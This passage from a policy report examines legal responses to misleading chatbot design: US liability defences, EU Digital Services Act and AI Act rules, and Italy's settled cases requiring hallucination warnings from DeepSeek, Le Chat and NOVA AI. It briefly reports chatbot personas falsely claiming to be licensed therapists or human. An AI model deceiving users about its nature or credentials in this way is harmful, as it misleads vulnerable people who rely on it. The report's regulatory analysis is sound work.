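A company may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Kentucky argues that the model's replies are Character Technologies' own product. That argument is convincing for replies the model generates, but less so for a tagline a user wrote, like the "licensed CBT therapist" line in the Consumer Federation of America's complaint.

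#### Something else caused the harm

A family that sues over a death must prove that the product helped cause it, and the company can point to illness, trouble at home or other influences. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026. The separate effect of a warning would be even harder to prove because a transcript, as in Wongbandue's case, cannot show whether the user read the warning.

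This defence is weaker against a regulator's deception claim, because the regulator must show that the design is likely to mislead people about something material, but not that it injured anyone. The defence matters more if the FTC calls a design unfair instead, because an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury. It also matters for part of the money Kentucky seeks. To recover profits from deception, the state would have to show roughly how much of Character.AI's income came from it, and some subscribers knew what they were talking to.

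## European enforcement on deceptive design and chatbot warnings

In the European Union, the law that applies to a misleading chatbot screen depends partly on what kind of service shows it. The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines. Consumer law applies to any business that deals with consumers. The AI Act regulates AI systems and is the only one of the three with a rule specifically about telling people that they are talking to an AI system.

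### What Article 25 forbids

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which the European Commission used against X's check mark, bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service". The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also bans designs that otherwise materially distort or impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the Act's preamble, a design can do this on purpose or merely in effect, so a regulator need not prove intent.

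The ban applies only to online platforms. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines a platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. Most small companies are exempt even if they run one.

Article 25 also leaves out practices "covered by" the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR, its data protection law. This exception could be very large, depending on what "covered" means. If the directive covers every commercial practice aimed at consumers, Article 25 mainly protects people who use a platform for work. If it covers only the practices it bans, Article 25 can still apply to other designs that mislead consumers. The Commission's decision against X is hard to reconcile with the first reading, since many of X's users are consumers. It doesn't fit the second well either, because calling an unverified account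 "verified" would probably count as misleading consumers under the directive too.

### Chatbots inside platforms and on their own

A chatbot inside a social network appears on an interface that Article 25 of the Digital Services Act already regulates. In October 2025 the Commission said that large AI models could fall under the Act if a company integrated them into a service already designated under it, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. An AI character's public profile on Instagram, with its name, picture and badge, is therefore a fairly clear target for enforcement.

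It is less clear whether Article 25 covers private chats, because messages to one person do not go to the public. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for its messaging. If a European user met a persona like "Big sis Billie" in Messenger, Article 25 might apply to her public profile but not to the notice that scrolled away in the chat.

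A stand-alone chatbot usually gives its answers to one user, so the conversation doesn't fit the definition of a platform. Character.AI is a mixed case, since it publishes characters that users have written. A character's false claim to hold a licence looks like platform content when it appears in a public tagline, but not when it appears in a private reply.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, its first designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had counted 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of its service and submit to independent audits.

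This does not bring ChatGPT's footer under Article 25, which binds platforms, not search engines. The risk assessment could still cover the footer indirectly, because OpenAI has to examine risks from the design of its service and "related systems", including risks to public health and mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a related system. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and has not decided how the Act applies to the part that answers without searching the web.

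### Italy's complaints against three chatbots

Consumer law has no such gap for stand-alone chatbots. In 2025, Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), used it to investigate three: DeepSeek, from China; Le Chat, from the French company Mistral AI; and NOVA AI, an app from the Turkish company ScaleUp that gives access to other companies' models. The AGCM suspected all three companies of failing to tell users clearly, immediately and intelligibly that answers could contain hallucinations.

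*Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, quotes the complaint about DeepSeek. According to the complaint, the chat window showed only "AI-generated, for reference only", in English, even to people who wrote and received answers in Italian. The home, sign-up and log-in pages did not mention errors. The terms of use did, but they were also only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page and click a link to find them.

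When the competition authority checked Le Chat on 10 April 2025, it found no warning in the chat window or on the pages before it. The information was in the terms and the help centre, in languages other than Italian. NOVA AI had no warning anywhere, not even in its terms, according to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026). ScaleUp was also vague about what it was selling. Free users could choose among several models, but only GPT-4o mini answered, and choosing any other model brought up a subscription offer.

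Italian law bans unfair practices that affect a consumer's "commercial decision". The competition authority argued that choosing DeepSeek over a rival is such a decision, and in the NOVA AI complaint it added that this holds even when the user pays nothing. It cited several Italian court rulings that free products fall under consumer law, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*. The missing warning could also affect people's later decisions when they rely on an answer about health, money or law.

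The second part of this theory is stronger than the first. A general warning on every chatbot could help someone decide whether to ask a chatbot or a pharmacist, but it doesn't help anyone choose between DeepSeek and Le Chat, because all chatbots can hallucinate.

#### What the companies answered

DeepSeek argued that no company has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its users already had enough information. Besides the line under the typing box, it already added "This response is AI generated, for reference only" to answers on sensitive subjects, according to the decision (AGCM, 2025).

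According to the Mistral decision (AGCM, 2026), Mistral AI also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began to promote Le Chat in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad. Until then, it said, the site was merely accessible from Italy. It added that everyone knows AI can hallucinate, that new users had to accept the terms in a pop-up, and that Le Chat's answers generally advised people to check them where necessary.

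The survey by Kelley and colleagues gives the common-knowledge argument some support, but people who know that a chatbot makes mistakes may not know that it can invent a court case. The argument about Le Chat's answers depends heavily on the model, as the studies of medical disclaimers showed.

### The banners and deadlines

The companies offered commitments, and the authority made them binding and closed each case without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. PPC Land (2026) describes the commitments in all three cases, including NOVA AI's. The wording in the table is translated from Italian.

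| Service | Case closed | Permanent warning | Position | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16 December 2025 | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | Directly below the typing box | 90 days |
| Le Chat, website | 17 February 2026 | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Find out more." | Directly below the typing box | Already in place |
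| Le Chat, app | 17 February 2026 | "Possible errors in the answers. Find out more." | Directly below the typing box | Already in place |
| NOVA AI | 21 April 2026 | "AI answers may be inaccurate. Be sure to check that the information is correct." | On the website, and above the chat window in the app | 60 days |

AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the press release on all three cases, describes the warnings as below the chat windows, while PPC Land reports that NOVA AI's appears above the window in the app. In either position, the warning stays in view, and each one links to the terms of use in Italian. DeepSeek and NOVA AI also show a warning on the sign-up page, before the button that creates the account.

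In its *Formulario impegni* (2025), the document that sets out its commitments, DeepSeek agreed to add a further warning at the end of answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance: "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy." The company also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, penalising invented answers during later training and prioritising authoritative sources when the model searches the web. PPC Land notes that DeepSeek must report that it has taken these measures, but need not show that the error rate has fallen.

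Mistral AI made the existing disclaimer in Le Chat larger and increased its contrast with the background. The disclaimer follows the language setting of the browser or app, whereas DeepSeek's warning appears in Italian when the user writes in Italian. An Italian who uses Le Chat in an English-language browser will therefore see the warning in English. In its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, Mistral AI says that matching the language of the user's messages would require processing more data and could make the screen keep changing for people who write in several languages.

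DeepSeek and Mistral AI had 120 days to report that they had carried out their commitments, and NOVA AI had 90. A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million and, if it does so repeatedly, a suspension of business for up to 30 days. These penalties do not apply to the earlier screens. The authority can also reopen a case if the facts change or a company gave it incomplete or misleading information.

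The settlement secured the warnings without a long court case, which was useful because DeepSeek has no office outside China. The authority got no response when it first tried to notify DeepSeek of the investigation in April 2025, and it eventually published the notice in its bulletin. But because the case was settled, no court has tested the theory about free chatbots, and another company can still argue that a vague English notice is lawful.

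### Whether the Italian banners will make people check

The commitments deal with real defects, because some users previously saw no warning and others saw one they could not read. But DeepSeek's notice was already under the typing box, so the main changes to it were the language, the wording and the link.

The competition authority called DeepSeek's new banner effective because of its text, its graphic prominence and its link to the terms. It said the word "always" and the mention of inaccuracies made the message stronger. These are sensible reasons to expect people to understand the banner, but the authority cited no test in its decision of whether they check more answers.

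The experiments give little reason to expect that they will. Le Chat's new line is very close to ChatGPT's notice, which had no detectable effect on reliance. Those studies compared people who saw a notice with people who did not, which is roughly the change DeepSeek has made for Italians who read no English. Daily repetition may weaken the banners further, and few users are likely to open the link.

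DeepSeek's extra line inside medical, legal and financial answers has better support. It appears with the answer it concerns and only on subjects where a mistake can do serious harm. Bo and colleagues found some benefit from a similar request at the end of each piece of advice, but the result was fragile. But DeepSeek's line comes after the answer and doesn't say what to check, unlike the dose warning in the redesigned companion screen.

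The authority's stated aim was for consumers to choose knowingly "whether, when and how" to use these services. A readable warning serves that aim even if some people decide to take the risk, so it would be unfair to judge the remedy only by whether people check answers. But the authority also relied on the harm that wrong answers can do to later decisions, and a warning reduces that harm only if it changes what users do. The authority could ask the companies to show different warnings to randomly chosen groups of users and report how often each group opens a source.

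### Two Italian authorities and one chatbot

Because the companies offered their chatbots online, the competition authority had to ask Italy's communications authority, the Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni (AGCOM), for an opinion in each case. AGCOM, which oversees the Digital Services Act in Italy, refused all three times. It said that the cases concerned that Act and so fell under its own authority.

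AGCOM argued that DeepSeek works as a search engine because it searches websites in general, gathers other people's content, combines this with information already in the model and gives one answer. It relied on the preamble to the AI Act, which says that AI systems may be provided as intermediary services and gives the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites.

The competition authority replied with a test. It typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that it was well and asked how the user was. DeepSeek's search function is optional, and the chatbot can explain Pythagoras's theorem or write a poem without consulting any website.

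AGCM also said that AGCOM had not shown that DeepSeek was an intermediary service, which a search engine must be under the Digital Services Act. The preamble says only that AI systems "may" be such services. Even if DeepSeek is one, the Act leaves consumer law in force, and Italian law gives the competition authority sole power over unfair commercial practices, including those that also break sector rules. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that sector rules override consumer law only where a company cannot comply with both.

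The competition authority seems right on this last point, because nothing in the Digital Services Act prevents a chatbot from telling Italians in Italian that it can be wrong. On whether chatbots are search engines, ChatGPT's later designation supports AGCOM for the search function and the competition authority for ordinary conversation. The competition authority simply went ahead with its own cases, although PPC Land says that the dispute was resolved in its favour. AGCOM reserved the right to act itself and asked for a new agreement on dividing such work between them.

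The outcome matters for several practical reasons:

- **Penalties.** Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros (an invented figure), that is 600 million, compared with the 10 million that the Italian commitments put at stake.
- **Who acts.** Under the Act, a company based in the EU answers mainly to the authorities of its home country. For Mistral AI that would be France, so Italy would have to work through French officials.
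- **Which duties apply.** AGCOM mentioned the ban on deceiving or manipulating users, but Article 25 binds only platforms. If DeepSeek is a search engine, as AGCOM says, that ban doesn't reach it unless it is also a platform.

The last point is a strong reason not to rely on the Digital Services Act alone for chatbot warnings. If AGCOM's view had displaced consumer law, a stand-alone chatbot might have been covered by neither set of rules on misleading design.

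### Article 50 of the AI Act

Unlike the Italian cases, which concerned error warnings, Article 50 of the AI Act covers AI disclosures. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act's timetable, the duty applies from 2 August 2026, and a breach can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

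Article 50 does not require a warning about hallucinations. BDK Advokati made this point about DeepSeek and ScaleUp, and it explains why the Italian authority needed consumer law.

Under the Act, a company need not give the notice if, in the circumstances, it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person that they are dealing with an AI. Someone who opens ChatGPT's website probably needs no notice. The exception is much harder to apply to a persona with a woman's name and photograph that appears among friends in a user's inbox, even if most users would guess that it is an AI.

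That standard gives limited help to a confused user like Thongbue Wongbandue. Under the Act's preamble, companies should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but only to the extent that the system is also meant for them. A general messaging app has many older users, so its owner could not easily claim that it never expected them.

When a notice is necessary, it must be "clear and distinguishable" and reach the person no later than the first interaction. Article 50 does not require it to stay on the screen or appear again. The notice at the top of Wongbandue's chat would probably have met the deadline, although a few messages pushed it out of view. New York's law at least requires a reminder after three hours.

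Article 50 also does not specify what happens when a character later claims to be human. A regulator could reasonably argue that a company has not designed its system to inform people if the system contradicts the notice when they ask. Consumer law offers a more direct route, because "I'm REAL" is a false statement about the product.

The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 50. The Commission can use them to explain when it is obvious that someone is dealing with an AI, or how large a label should be, but it cannot use them to turn a duty to inform people at first contact into a duty to keep reminding them.

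### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

A future EU Digital Fairness Act could deal with interface design more directly by addressing dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission has held a public consultation on it. In February 2026, when the law was still a plan, the digital rights network EDRi called for it to be "a new Regulation on structural fairness" (quoted from Agence Europe's *EDRi believes EU must tackle design of online platforms directly*). If the law covered all traders, it could apply to the interfaces of stand-alone chatbots that Article 25 does not cover.

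In *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act*, the law firm Freshfields objects that the consultation asks about banning whole features, including personalisation. It argues that rules prescribing particular designs would stop companies from experimenting and make services more alike. The objection has some force for chatbot warnings. A law requiring every chatbot to carry a fixed footer would lock in one of the least promising designs and give companies less reason to try putting a warning beside the doubtful answer. A rule that the rest of the screen must not contradict the warning would leave companies free to test better designs.
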